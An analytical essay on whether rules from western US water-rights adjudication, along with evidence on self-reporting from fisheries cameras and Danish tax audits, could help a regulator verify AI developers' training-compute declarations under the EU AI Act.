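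In 1994, Idaho's legislature tried to give its director even more weight. It declared the director an "independent expert" who was not a party to the case, and ordered courts to decree any part of the director's report that drew no objection. The state's Supreme Court allowed the director to stop being a party and the report to remain prima facie evidence. But it held that judges decide who is an expert in their courtrooms, and that the legislature can't make a decree automatic. When no one objects, judges instead apply the ordinary rules for cases in which one side doesn't respond. The code still contains both the expert provision and the automatic decree provision.

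In the first three areas of the Snake River basin to go through this process, the court decreed more than 90 percent of the rights as the department had recommended, without objection. This is good evidence that the procedure was workable, but weaker evidence that the amounts were right, because a claimant would have no reason to object to a generous recommendation and the neighbours might not notice it.

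### Objections, decrees and enforcement

Any claimant in the Idaho case could object to any part of a report, including another person's right. Claimants had from 60 days to object, for a report with up to 500 claims, to 180 days for one with more than 5,000. The court referred each objection to a special master, a lawyer who hears disputes on a judge's behalf. The special master first had the parties and the department's staff discuss a settlement. If the department didn't accept the terms, the matter went to a hearing.

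At trial, which has no jury, the department's agent usually testified first and explained the recommendation, and the parties could then cross-examine the agent. Idaho law requires the court to conclude by issuing a partial decree that states each element of the disputed right.

The department sends copies of the decrees to watermasters, the local officials who distribute water from the streams. Enforcement then depends on priority. An Idaho Supreme Court opinion by Chief Justice Bevan describes an example from the Wood River Valley in 2021, when an unprecedented drought was expected. After a six-day hearing, the director found that no water was available for the valley's junior groundwater rights because pumping was taking water from streams that older rights depended on.

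Even with a decree, the department still has to estimate how much water there will be in a given year. *Rules for groundwater users* (Sparks, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the director forecast that senior users of the Snake River could be 181,600 acre-feet short that season. Junior groundwater users who hadn't joined a plan to offset the effects of their pumping risked a shutoff.

### New users prove their use as they begin

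Adjudication mostly reconstructs old uses. A new user applies for a permit, builds the ditches or wells, and then has to prove the completed use to get a licence, so the evidence is recent and comes from the applicant.

Oregon requires a survey by a certified examiner at this stage, and Idaho has a similar system. Under Idaho Administrative Code's *Examination for Beneficial Use*, a certified examiner or the department's staff prepare a field report, and a report by an outside examiner must carry an engineer's or geologist's seal. The examiner traces the water from its source to the fields and on to any stream it returns to. The report lists the make, capacity and serial number of each pump and measuring device at the source. It also maps the irrigated land, explains how the permit holder met each condition, and describes any use that the permit doesn't cover.

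The examiner has to separate water used under the new right from water used under older rights that share the same ditch or field. Otherwise a farmer could count the same water twice, once under each right.

Idaho then limits the new right to the smallest of four amounts: what the permit allows, what the holder's examination fee covers, what the equipment can carry, and what the holder beneficially used before submitting proof. Suppose the permit and the fee both cover 2 cubic feet per second, the pump can deliver 1.6, and the holder has irrigated 60 acres. Idaho's usual limit is 1 cubic foot per second for every 50 acres, or 1.2 for 60 acres. The licence will be for 1.2, unless the director accepts that the land needs more.

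For small uses, such as irrigating up to five acres, the examiner can rely on receipts, tax records and photographs instead of a visit. If the department needs more information about an examiner's report and doesn't get it in time, the permit's priority date, which sets its place in the queue for water, moves one day later for each day of delay. In a dry region, losing priority can hurt the permit holder more than a fine would, and the department doesn't have to prove that anyone lied.

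The examination controls the rate of use better than the total. For irrigation directly from a stream, the examiner doesn't have to report an annual volume. A flow of one cubic foot per second delivers 1.98 acre-feet a day. A farmer who spread that over 50 acres continuously from April through October would use about 8.5 acre-feet per acre, whereas the same rules normally limit stored water to 5. Only the general requirement of beneficial use would limit the farmer's total, and an examiner who visited once would not see the whole season.

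### Losing a right by not using it

Because the right comes from use, a holder who stops using the water can lose the right. Under Idaho's forfeiture statute, quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, this happens if the holder fails for five years to put the water to the beneficial use for which it was appropriated.

The law was less clear about someone who used only part of their water. In 1996 the court in charge of the Snake River case held that Idaho had no partial forfeiture, so a farmer who had used 3 out of 10 cubic feet per second would have kept the right to all 10. The Idaho Supreme Court reversed that ruling the following year. Jacobson (1998) argued that partial forfeiture was consistent with Idaho's requirement of beneficial use. This seems right, because if use limits the size of a right when a court first recognises it, there is little reason to ignore a long decline in use afterwards.

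But forfeiture also gives people a reason to take water they don't need, or to claim they took it. A farmer who installs efficient sprinklers and honestly reports the saving may lose part of the water right. The rule depends on accurate information about use but discourages people from providing it, which matters a great deal when the only reports come from users.

### Why adjudication takes so long

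Washington filed its case over the Yakima River in 1977, and the court issued the final decree on 9 May 2019. The case involved more than 4,000 claims, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Water From a Glacier Reaches the Ocean Eventually*. Several parties appealed. Washington State Department of Ecology's *Ecology v Acquavella* dates the state Supreme Court's decision to November 2021 and puts the number of rights in the case at about 2,300.

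Idaho's Snake River case took 27 years and ended with decrees on 158,690 claims. Arizona's case over the Gila River began in 1974 and still has no final decree.

The number of claims explains little about how long a case takes. Idaho resolved almost 5,900 claims a year on average, while Washington resolved about 100. In Washington's Yakima basin, the court had completed 30 of the 31 watersheds more than a decade before the final decree. In the last one, the Yakama Nation and the United States were in dispute with an irrigation district. A few parties with a lot at stake can delay a case longer than thousands of ordinary claims can.

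Idaho also reduced the work by letting households and livestock owners with very small uses postpone their claims and, in 1994, by ending the requirement that the department investigate rights under federal law. The department's adjudication staff never had more than about 40 full-time employees, or one for every 4,000 claims.

The court tried to save time by creating a simpler category for minor disputes, such as a disagreement over fewer than 40 acres. These turned out to be as complex as the major disputes and took about as much work, because it takes as much evidence to establish what happened on a small field decades ago as on a large one. The court therefore made little use of the distinction in later years.

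The argument against adjudication is that it finishes too late to govern the use it describes. In Washington, the final decree came 42 years after the 1977 drought. In Idaho, the photographs that staff used to check fields were 27 years old by the time the judge signed the final decree. In the meantime, people sold land and moved their diversions. Whenever someone applied to change a right after the director had reported on it, the court had to pause that claim until the department dealt with the application.

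Courts can issue orders before a case ends, so this criticism goes too far if it means that nothing happens until then. The Yakima court issued conditional orders from 1989 onwards, as it completed each part of the basin, and Montana distributes water under temporary decrees while its cases continue. But early orders come most easily where users mostly agree, and in the Yakima basin the users with the most heated disputes waited longest to learn how much water was theirs.

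## How accurate were self-reports of use once someone measured them?

A water adjudication ends with a figure for each farm, but the court seldom learns how accurate that figure is. Fishing boats and tax returns allow better comparisons, because people first reported their own catch or income and someone then checked it by other means. The evidence from water is less direct, but it covers two problems that a compute regulator may also face: users who gain by overstating their use, and meters that can't be trusted.

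### Water rights, estimated use and poor meters

California has granted rights to far more water than it has. Grantham and Viers (2014), in *100 years of California's water rights system*, added up 12,621 active rights that users had applied for since 1914. These came to about 400 billion cubic metres a year, roughly five times the state's average annual runoff. Much of the total was for hydropower, which doesn't consume the water. Without the rights used only for hydropower, the total was 149 billion cubic metres, compared with about 30 billion that people withdrew.

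The comparison is good evidence that a right on paper is a poor guide to use, but it doesn't show that users overstated their needs fivefold, and it can't give an error rate for self-reports. The "face value" of a right estimates the most its holder could require, and the holder may lawfully use much less. Two farms can also hold rights to the same water if runoff from one flows to the other. The 30 billion is itself a government estimate, not a total of meter readings.

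California's permit holders have a reason to over-report their use, according to Grantham and Viers, as do Idaho farmers who risk forfeiture. The state had begun to require holders of older rights to report their use, but it didn't systematically check those reports. Grantham and Viers left them out of their analysis because they were incomplete and of uncertain quality. During the 2014 drought, the state ordered every user in certain watersheds to cut back. Grantham and Viers think it could have targeted particular users if it had known how much each one took.

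A developer near a compute threshold would want to understate its training run, but it could also hide an undeclared run from compute accounting by overstating the hours it spent serving customers.

Working meters would settle many of these questions, but the meters in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, which accounts for 40 percent of the country's agricultural production, did not settle them. In July 2017 the television programme *Four Corners* alleged widespread breaches of water law along the Barwon–Darling, a river system in the north of New South Wales. The state asked Ken Matthews, who had run two federal government departments, to investigate. He reported within weeks in *Independent investigation into NSW water management and compliance* (Matthews 2017).

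The investigator of water management in the Murray-Darling basin found that metering and monitoring fell short of the required standard, especially on the Barwon–Darling, according to Utility Magazine's *Interim report on the Murray-Darling basin allegations released* (2017). He called the state's enforcement "ineffectual", according to a Senate committee's account in Parliament of Australia's *Investigations into Basin-state water management*. NSW Ombudsman's *Investigation into water compliance and enforcement 2007–17* (2017) describes repeated earlier concerns about whether the government had properly supported and funded compliance and enforcement.

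Governments in the basin agreed a compliance compact in 2018. The Inspector-General of Water Compliance's *Compliance and enforcement across the Murray–Darling Basin* (2023) found that compliance activity had increased and that the public could see more information about it. But it was still hard to show how much compliance itself had improved. One likely reason is that poor metering before 2017 left no reliable baseline. The basin is therefore weak evidence of how much users had misreported their water use, but it is a good example of a regulator that had meters and still didn't know how much water was being used.

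### What fishers reported once cameras were on board

Commercial fishers in Australia's federally managed fisheries record in logbooks the fish they keep, the fish they throw back and any contact with protected animals such as turtles and dolphins. In July 2015 the Australian Fisheries Management Authority introduced cameras on boats in several fisheries. Analysts aimed to review footage of 10 percent of each boat's hauls, and the authority sent fishers feedback on how well their logbooks matched the footage.

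The instruction to record everything accurately had not changed, so a jump in the entries would suggest that the earlier ones were incomplete. In *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019) compared entries from the first two years with cameras to those from the six years before. They studied an east coast fishery that catches tuna and swordfish on long lines of baited hooks, and a Bass Strait fishery that catches gummy shark in gillnets. To limit the effect of boats coming and going, they included only boats that fished in all eight years, 28 in the tuna fishery and 16 in the gillnet fishery.

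The rates below are numbers of animals per 1,000 hooks in the tuna fishery and per 1,000 metres of net in the gillnet fishery. Target species are those crews set out to catch, byproduct species are others they usually keep, and bycatch species are those they usually throw back.

| Logbook entries | Before cameras | With cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuna fishery** | | | |
| Target species kept | 19.3 | 19.7 | Not significant |
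| Target species discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 | × 2.0 |
| Byproduct species discarded | 0.39 | 0.93 | × 2.4 |
| Bycatch species discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 | × 2.2 |
| Marine turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 | × 6 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | × 9 |
| **Gillnet fishery** | | | |
| Target species kept | 12.7 | 14.6 | Not significant |
| Target species discarded | 0.07 | 0.19 | × 2.7 |
| Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | × 12 |
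| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | × 11 |

Fishers reported keeping about as many fish as before. Emery and colleagues expected this, because kept fish were already independently checked when the boat landed them. Nobody similarly checked fish thrown back into the sea, and reported discards in the tuna fishery roughly doubled. Reports of protected animals, which can lead to closures and tighter rules, rose the most.

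Some of these figures are less precise than they look. The study used a strict significance test, and its margin of error for target fish kept in the tuna fishery runs from an 11 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, so fishers could have slightly under-reported kept fish before 2015 without the study detecting it. The multiples for protected animals are based on very rare events. Even with cameras, tuna boats reported only about one seabird for every 185,000 hooks. The rate for seals and sea lions before cameras is so small that, because of rounding alone, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 8 to 25.

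### More reports or more animals?

Boats might really have caught more turtles and dolphins after 2015. The study can't rule this out because it didn't compare them with boats that fished the same waters in the same years without cameras. Emery and colleagues think it unlikely that so many species became easier to catch at once while landings stayed steady. Turtles, seabirds and marine mammals also breed too slowly for their numbers to multiply within two years.

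Crews discard fish they can't sell, but changes in the market could explain only a small part of the extra discards. Tuna boats kept about 0.3 fewer bycatch fish per 1,000 hooks after 2015, which Emery and colleagues suspect was due to the market, while reported discards of these species rose by 3.8 per 1,000 hooks.

Earlier comparisons with records kept by observers on the boats also found under-reporting. In an Australian sardine fishery, fishers reported 3.6 percent of the dolphin encirclements that observers recorded and 1.9 percent of the deaths. For two species of shark in the tuna fishery, the estimated shortfall was between 23 and 28 percent. Because the errors vary so widely, a regulator can't use the error found in one kind of report to correct another.

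A New Zealand trial had the comparison group that the Australian study lacked. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020), in *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, studied boats that fish for snapper with longlines near the sea floor. Some carried cameras from October 2016 and others did not. On the boats in the trial, reported seabird captures rose from 0.0044 to 0.0089 per 1,000 hooks.

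Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham then estimated the effect of the cameras with a statistical model that allowed for the season, the year, the boat and whether an observer was on board. Reported captures were 1.6 times higher with cameras when the model included only the boats in the trial, and 2.2 times higher when it included the whole fleet. A year with unusually many birds is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. But boats joined the trial voluntarily, and the organisers favoured those that had carried observers before. If these fishers already kept better records than most, cameras would have a larger effect on the rest of the fleet.

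New Zealand began requiring cameras on fishing boats in August 2023. By April 2024, reported albatross interactions had risen 3.5-fold and reported dolphin captures 6.8-fold compared with the period from 2018 until the cameras were installed, according to Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024). These figures came from the fishers' own reports, not the footage. The reported volume of discarded fish also rose by 46 percent (RNZ, 2024).

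The industry body, Seafood New Zealand, said at the time that fishers might be reporting more carefully because of the cameras. It later told the Otago Daily Times (*Dolphin catch increase could be 'random'*) that the rise in dolphin captures, by then 6.1-fold, could have several causes, including random fluctuations. Dolphin captures are rare enough for chance to matter. It is harder to believe that chance also raised the figures for albatrosses and discarded fish, when Australia's figures had risen too several years earlier.

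### Income that somebody else also reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, used random assignment to avoid the problem of changing conditions. From a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns in Denmark, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half.

Employers and banks report much of people's income directly to the tax authority. The 2010 working paper on the experiment, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, found that people evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, but on 37 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties reported 95 percent of all income, the overall rate works out to about 2 percent.

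Kleven and his co-authors conclude that tax evasion in Denmark is low mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, according to NBER's summary of their study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. A tax authority that knew only the overall evasion rate might instead conclude that Danes are simply honest.

The two rates come from different people in different situations. A shop owner has to report more of their income themselves than a salaried nurse does, and may differ from the nurse in other ways. The Australian logbooks reduce this problem because the same fishers, on the same boats, recorded both kept and discarded fish. Their reports also changed most where nobody else had a record. The 37 percent may be too low, since an audit can only find income that has left some evidence.

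When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of the chip-hours, but that record may not show what the chips were doing. The evidence from tax and fisheries suggests that a regulator should trust a developer's statement about purpose less than its statement about rented chip-hours, even if both appear in the same honest-looking declaration.

### Errors in the measurements

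When a report and a measurement disagree, the measurement may be the one that is wrong. Emery, Noriega and colleagues, in *Measuring congruence between electronic monitoring and logbook data*, compared fishers' logbooks with analysts' counts from footage of the same hauls. As in the earlier comparison, the records agreed better on kept fish than on discards. But in the tuna fishery, fishers reported more contacts with turtles and some other protected animals than the analysts did. Emery and colleagues concluded that the cameras needed a better view. An inspector who treated the footage as the truth would have counted the fishers' more thorough reports as errors.

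Neither record was reliably correct, so the team measured each difference against the higher of the two counts, arguing that neither side had a reason to exaggerate. If a fisher wrote down 38 fish and the analyst counted 53, the difference was 28 percent. The argument is fair for fish, but the method would be unsafe for water rights or declared compute use, where a user can benefit from a figure that is too high.

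Many errors were also honest mistakes. Fishers confused similar species, such as escolar and rudderfish. Earlier researchers found that fishers in Hawaii over-reported blue marlin because they mistook other fish for it, and under-reported blue sharks because they were too busy to record them all.

Emery, Noriega and Parsa (2023) later compared logbooks with footage from the Australian gillnet, hook and trap fishery in *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*. They again found high agreement on most kept fish and less on discards, as well as large differences between individual boats. A fleet average is useful for estimating how many dolphins die in nets, since some of the errors cancel out. However, knowing that developers' reports are accurate on average gives little help to a regulator deciding whether a particular model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

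Reporting can become very good under regular checks. In July 2026, New Zealand's government told the international commission for Pacific tuna fisheries that fishers had reported 97 percent of the protected-species captures that reviewers found on camera in 2025 (Ministry for Primary Industries, *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1*, 2026). According to the same report, cameras monitored 92 percent of the hooks that longline boats set. However, the 97 percent covers only captures visible in footage that somebody reviewed, so an animal that the cameras missed and the fisher left out would not lower it.

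Corrections also complicate comparisons of fishers' reports in New Zealand before and after cameras were installed. When footage shows an error in a report about protected species, Fisheries New Zealand works with the fisher to correct the data. Older reports couldn't be corrected this way, so part of the rise in reported captures may come from the corrections. The published figures don't separate them from what fishers first wrote down.

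### Why the reports improved

Installing a camera creates a record, gives the authorities evidence they can use to enforce the rules, and reminds the fisher that someone may be looking. These effects are hard to separate, but a few comparisons help.

Cameras alone don't seem to be enough to change what boats report. A pilot study in Palau compared the logbooks of longline boats with and without cameras and found no significant difference in reported catch or discards. Emery and colleagues note that nobody in Palau randomly checked the logbooks against the footage or sent feedback to the boats, as was done in Australia. The comparison was a small part of a trial with other aims, so it is limited evidence by itself.

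The Australian gillnet fishery provides better evidence, because its cameras were the same for every kind of entry. Managers had told fishers that the main aim was to improve reporting of dolphins and sea lions, and those reports increased about elevenfold or more. Six months after the cameras arrived, managers said they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards, and reported discards of byproduct and bycatch species did not rise significantly. For the first ten months, fishers also had to report only the weight of their discards, not the number, which may explain part of the difference. Still, fishers seem to have improved the entries they expected managers to care about.

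Random checks and feedback apparently produced this large improvement without heavy penalties. When Emery and colleagues wrote, the Australian programme had no general standard for logbook accuracy and no scheme of penalties for falling short. They recommend adding both, as in British Columbia, where a poor record can lead to a review of all of a boat's footage or to an observer on board at the fisher's expense. Such penalties might raise accuracy further.

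Reviewing every recording may not be necessary. Fisheries New Zealand's *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) found that fishers' reports agreed reasonably well with estimates of how many animals boats had captured, even when cameras were running but nobody had assessed the footage. The fishers could not have known in advance whose footage would go unwatched, which would explain why they reported carefully. Without cameras or an observer, fishers reported fewer captures than estimated, but the estimates seemed too high, so the size of that shortfall is uncertain.

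In the Danish experiment, people reported more income when they became more convinced that a false figure would be found, even without any new instrument to measure their income. A year after the audits, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them of a possible audit. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters increased self-reported income, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People who had been audited the year before also reported substantially more.

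This is encouraging for a regulator that can't inspect every data centre, since a moderate number of random checks might improve many declarations. But the letters came from an authority that could carry out the audits it threatened. The European Commission has not yet shown publicly that it can check a compute figure, and a developer that doubts the Commission could find an error has little reason to change its declaration.

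## Which rules of water law would work for compute declarations?

Several rules of western water law would help a regulator check compute figures, but some would have to be reversed, because a farmer gains by claiming too much water while a developer near a threshold gains by declaring too little compute.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply water rights law to compute, so the comparison here is an inference from the two bodies of law, and no court or regulator has tested it. The closest work is probably Asim's *Turning the Tide* (2026), which applies prior appropriation to the water that data centres consume, not to their computation.

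Other writers have borrowed from pollution control. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that developers obtain tradable permits for the compute in high-stakes training runs, with random audits and escalating penalties. It argues that compute suits permits because cloud companies already track it to the GPU-hour. That is a good argument for counting chip-hours, but it doesn't help a regulator check what the chips were used for.

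According to Smith's *Governing Water*, water law governs how people use water because it is hard to keep them away from it. Chips, by contrast, sit in guarded buildings, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes compute as "trivial to meter and to deny". This holds for whoever controls the chips, but a regulator still has to ask them for the readings. Developers also have less reason than farmers to declare their use, because they don't need a court to confirm their right to use their own chips.

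### Farmers claim too much and developers declare too little

Idaho's water department generally doesn't recommend more water than a person has claimed, and it limits a new user to the smallest of four amounts. These rules make sense because hardly anyone understates a claim to water. Near a threshold, a compute regulator should instead treat the declared figure as a minimum and, if it has several estimates, use the largest until the developer explains why it is too high.

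In some private lawsuits over water, Idaho divides the cost of the state's investigation among the claimants according to how much water each claims, under a provision reproduced by Idaho LexGraph. This discourages exaggeration a little, but a fee for each declared FLOP would give developers another reason to declare fewer. A flat fee for each model would be better.

### Standard quantities

Idaho uses standard amounts of water per acre when nobody has measured a farm's use. A compute regulator could similarly set a default utilisation for developers that supply no evidence of their own, though the number would be difficult to choose.

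Suppose a regulator knows that a training run took 7 million H100-hours but doesn't know the chips' utilisation. If it assumes a default of 40 percent, a mid-range figure, it will estimate the run at 9.97 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. A developer whose chips averaged 55 percent actually used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, so it would benefit from not reporting its utilisation. Any default near the average gives the developers that used the most compute a reason not to report.

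A default of 60 percent, the top of the usual range, puts the same run at 1.5 × 10^25. A developer that averaged 35 percent would have a reason to submit its readings, which would lower the figure to 8.7 × 10^24. The default is hard on a developer that kept no records, but large training runs routinely produce them, and a known default would give every developer a reason to keep them.

The regulator would also need a standard list of chip speeds. The European Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second for the H100. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the same chip's maximum as 133.8 trillion at 16-bit precision, apparently because they use a rating that excludes the circuits designed for AI. A developer that used the lower number with the same utilisation would reduce its declared total by a factor of more than seven without changing its logs. *Practical Principles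 for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists resistance to such gaming as one of its aims for a counting standard.

Standard quantities would work well for compute declarations, but only for converting chip-hours to FLOP. A regulator can't use them to determine how many chip-hours a developer left out.

### Certified examiners

When someone in Oregon finishes developing a new use of water, a certified examiner prepares a claim for it. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Claim of Beneficial Use* requires the claim to describe the use in enough detail for the state to decide whether it met the permit's terms. The examiner must leave out any water that the permit doesn't cover or that the holder didn't use beneficially. The claim must also match existing water rights on record, unless the examiner supplies evidence of an error in the record. The state can refuse a claim that breaks the rules,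 and it can inspect the site afterwards.

An examiner could do similar work soon after a training run, while the logs and the engineers are still available. Oregon's examiner leaves out doubtful uses because the client wants a larger figure. That instruction would have to be reversed for compute, so that doubtful uses are counted, because the client wants a smaller figure. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the EU's cumulative count, which would include all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters and allow exclusions only under clear criteria.

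The requirement to match existing records would also be useful. If a developer runs three projects on one cluster, the examiner could check that the projects' chip-hours add up to the cluster's total. Otherwise the developer could tell one examiner that a block of hours served customers and the next that the same hours went to failed experiments.

The weakness is that an examiner sees only what the client shows them. An Oregon examiner can look for a second ditch while walking the land, but a developer can train a model in a data centre the examiner does not know about.

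### An agency finding that others can challenge

In Idaho, the director's report to the court stands unless someone brings evidence against it. The regulator could similarly publish a finding of how much compute a model took, which would stand unless the developer or anyone else brought evidence against it.

Some details of the Idaho procedure would help keep this fair. Under Idaho law, a farmer who disputes a boundary that the department drew digitally doesn't have to produce a digital map in reply, and the digital boundary carries no extra weight. Similarly, a developer that disputes an estimate based on satellite images shouldn't need satellite images of its own.

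The same law specifies the legal effect of outside records. For livestock watering on federal land, the director must accept the date of the first federal grazing permit as evidence of when the use began, unless the claimant proves an earlier date. A compute law could similarly treat a cloud company's bill as establishing a run's chip-hours unless the developer shows that the bill is wrong.

Objections from neighbours would carry over much less well. A false claim on a stream takes water from other farmers, who may have watched the claimant's fields for years. An AI developer that understates a training run does not take any compute from its rivals. They may suffer some competitive harm if it escapes duties that they have to meet, but they rarely know how long it trained a model or on how many chips.

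The lack of objections to a compute finding would therefore mean little. A regulator could help by publishing the figures, as Idaho does when it puts a copy of the director's report in the courthouse of each affected county. Research groups such as Epoch AI, which already estimate the compute of well-known models, could then point out figures that look wrong. A wrong figure would not take compute from these groups, as it could take water from a neighbour on a stream, but they have more relevant skills than most such neighbours. Developers would probably object that publication reveals commercial secrets, although a single total in FLOP reveals much less than chip logs or a description of the training data.

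The other obstacle is time. Even if nobody objects, Idaho's law allows at least 60 days for objections and another 60 before the hearing, which makes at least 120 days in all. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can use 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so a developer could complete four runs of that size while waiting for one finding.

There would be far fewer compute cases than water cases, since they would involve dozens of companies rather than tens of thousands of water users. But in Washington's Yakima basin, the cases of a few large users took longest, and large AI developers can also afford long cases. Because a model might be obsolete before a dispute over its training is settled, a compute finding would have to take effect provisionally, as water orders did in Yakima. The developer would have to meet its duties while the dispute continues.

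### What happens to those who don't file

A water user who fails to file a required claim in an Idaho adjudication can lose the water right altogether. This is probably the most effective rule in the system and the hardest to copy, because a developer that does not declare a training run has no equivalent right to lose.

The law could make developers lose something else if they don't file a declaration. The EU, for example, could bar a company from selling a model until the company has filed a compute figure for it. That would work for models on the market but not for one that a developer keeps for its own use.

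Under a broader rule, the regulator would presume that unexplained chip-hours went to training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s, which could supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and can account for 75 million of them. At 40 percent utilisation, the remaining 12.6 million could have produced 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would treat that as one training run above the EU threshold unless the developer showed otherwise.

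The presumption would often be wrong, because the chips may have stood idle or worked on ten small models. It would still be reasonable if the developer could easily correct it with its own logs. But the regulator would have to know how many chips the developer owns or rents. Idaho's officials used county tax rolls to find landowners who hadn't filed, and a compute regulator would need a comparable list.

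*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, treats under-reporting of planned compute as the main route to unsanctioned training. It calls the problem "shallow" because many people are already working on it and there are promising proposals, such as auditing the few data centres that can train these models. That seems too optimistic, because finding a large data centre is much easier than showing which of its chip-hours went to an undeclared run.

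### A disputed declaration

Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that its new model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It calculated this with the parameter formula, using the model's 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission then obtains rental records for 21 million H100-hours over the same period and, assuming 40 percent utilisation, calculates 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

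The figures differ by a factor of 3.75. This is larger than the usual difference between honest methods but well below the factor of 10 that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance, so the size of the gap doesn't settle the case.

Low utilisation is an unlikely explanation. The chips would have had to average about 11 percent utilisation to produce only 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all 21 million hours. Even at 20 percent, the bottom of the usual range, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25, still above the threshold. Showing that the chips had recalculated intermediate results would not be enough either, because that could remove at most a quarter of the Commission's figure, leaving 2.25 × 10^25.

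The developer needs to argue that most of the hours had nothing to do with this model, because at 40 percent utilisation about 7 million hours would bring the model to the threshold. The dispute is therefore about the other 14 million hours, when the developer says the chips were serving customers.

If the law followed Montana, the declaration would count as evidence that its contents were true, and the Commission would need evidence to contradict it. The rental records show how many hours the developer bought but not what it did with them. The developer could therefore give its explanation without any supporting evidence and still have a good chance of winning.

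If the law followed Idaho's, the Commission's finding of 3 × 10^25 would stand until the developer produced evidence against it. The developer would need job logs or records of customer traffic, not just a statement about its customers, and would lose if the judge remained undecided. In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Idaho Supreme Court required someone who objected to the director's report to come forward with evidence.

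For compute, the duty to produce evidence is likely to matter more than the burden of persuasion, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Once a judge has the logs, the burden of persuasion matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced, unless the law also demands a stricter standard of proof.

The table shows how a judge would classify the model, depending on how likely the judge thinks the true total is to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Lawyers disagree about whether standards of proof can be expressed as percentages, so the 75 percent figure is only an illustration.

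| Rule | 40% likely | 50% likely | 65% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission must show that "above" is more likely than not | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| Commission must meet a stricter standard, such as 75% | Below | Below | Below | Above |
| Developer must show that "below" is more likely than not | Below | Above | Above | Above |

The judge only has to decide whether the model's compute exceeded the 10^25 threshold, not whether the developer's figure of 8 × 10^24 or the Commission's estimate of 3 × 10^25 is correct. The model would still be above the threshold if the Commission's estimate were twice the true figure. The developer loses if it has understated its compute by just over a fifth.

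### What the AI Act settles

The EU AI Act's rebuttable presumption is about a model's capabilities, and it applies only after someone has established that the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The right to rebut it doesn't help resolve a dispute over the compute figure either, because the developer may argue only that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition.

If the Commission proves that a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer has to argue for an exception. The Act doesn't appear to specify who must prove the compute figure or how convincing the proof must be. The Commission can demand records and fine a developer that withholds them or gives misleading answers, so in practice the developer bears some of the duty to produce evidence. This power is less useful once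 the developer has supplied plausible logs that nobody can check.

The Commission may be able to regulate a disputed model without proving its compute. As Erben and colleagues explain, the Act also allows for classifying a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results and how widely people use it. If the model performs as well as the most advanced ones, the Commission could impose the same duties on its developer. This wouldn't show that the developer had made a false declaration, however, so it would do little to deter future false declarations.

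A sensible compromise would use different standards for duties and for fines. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that a threshold should serve as a filter and trigger further scrutiny. If crossing it mainly leads to closer examination, a mistaken finding does limited harm, so the Idaho rule seems fair. But a fine for a false statement could reach hundreds of millions of euros, so the Commission should carry the burden and meet a stricter standard before imposing one. In the example, 65 percent would be enough to impose the duties but not the fine.

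An agency has less reason to be careful when its estimate is given this much weight. Idaho's staff visited most of the farms where they couldn't rely on an existing licence. A compute regulator that had only multiplied a rental bill by an assumed utilisation should at least have to disclose both numbers, so the developer knows what it needs to disprove.

### When does an honest declaration pay?

A developer that cares only about money is better off declaring honestly when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from a false figure. If a false declaration is worth €60 million and the fine is €600 million, the chance of being caught must exceed 10 percent.

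*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a fuller version of the condition. It was written for AI agents whose explanations are subject to audit, but the arithmetic is the same for companies:

p × (V + L) ≥ V + C(false) − C(honest)

p is the probability of detection, V is the gain if the false report succeeds, L is the penalty, and the two C terms are the costs of preparing a false report and an honest one. If those costs are equal, the condition becomes p × L ≥ (1 − p) × V. This version assumes that a developer caught cheating loses the gain. A developer that avoided its duties for a year and won customers during that time would keep most of its gain even if caught, so the simpler rule fits better.

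The next table uses the simpler rule to compare California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation with the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each cell gives the chance of being caught above which honest reporting is more profitable than misreporting. The gains from misreporting are invented, and the table treats dollars and euros as equal.

| Gain from a false figure | California: fine of 1 million | EU, turnover up to 500 million: fine of 15 million | EU, turnover of 20 billion: fine of 600 million |
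|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| 5 million | Cannot deter | 33% | 0.8% |
| 60 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 10% |
| 900 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

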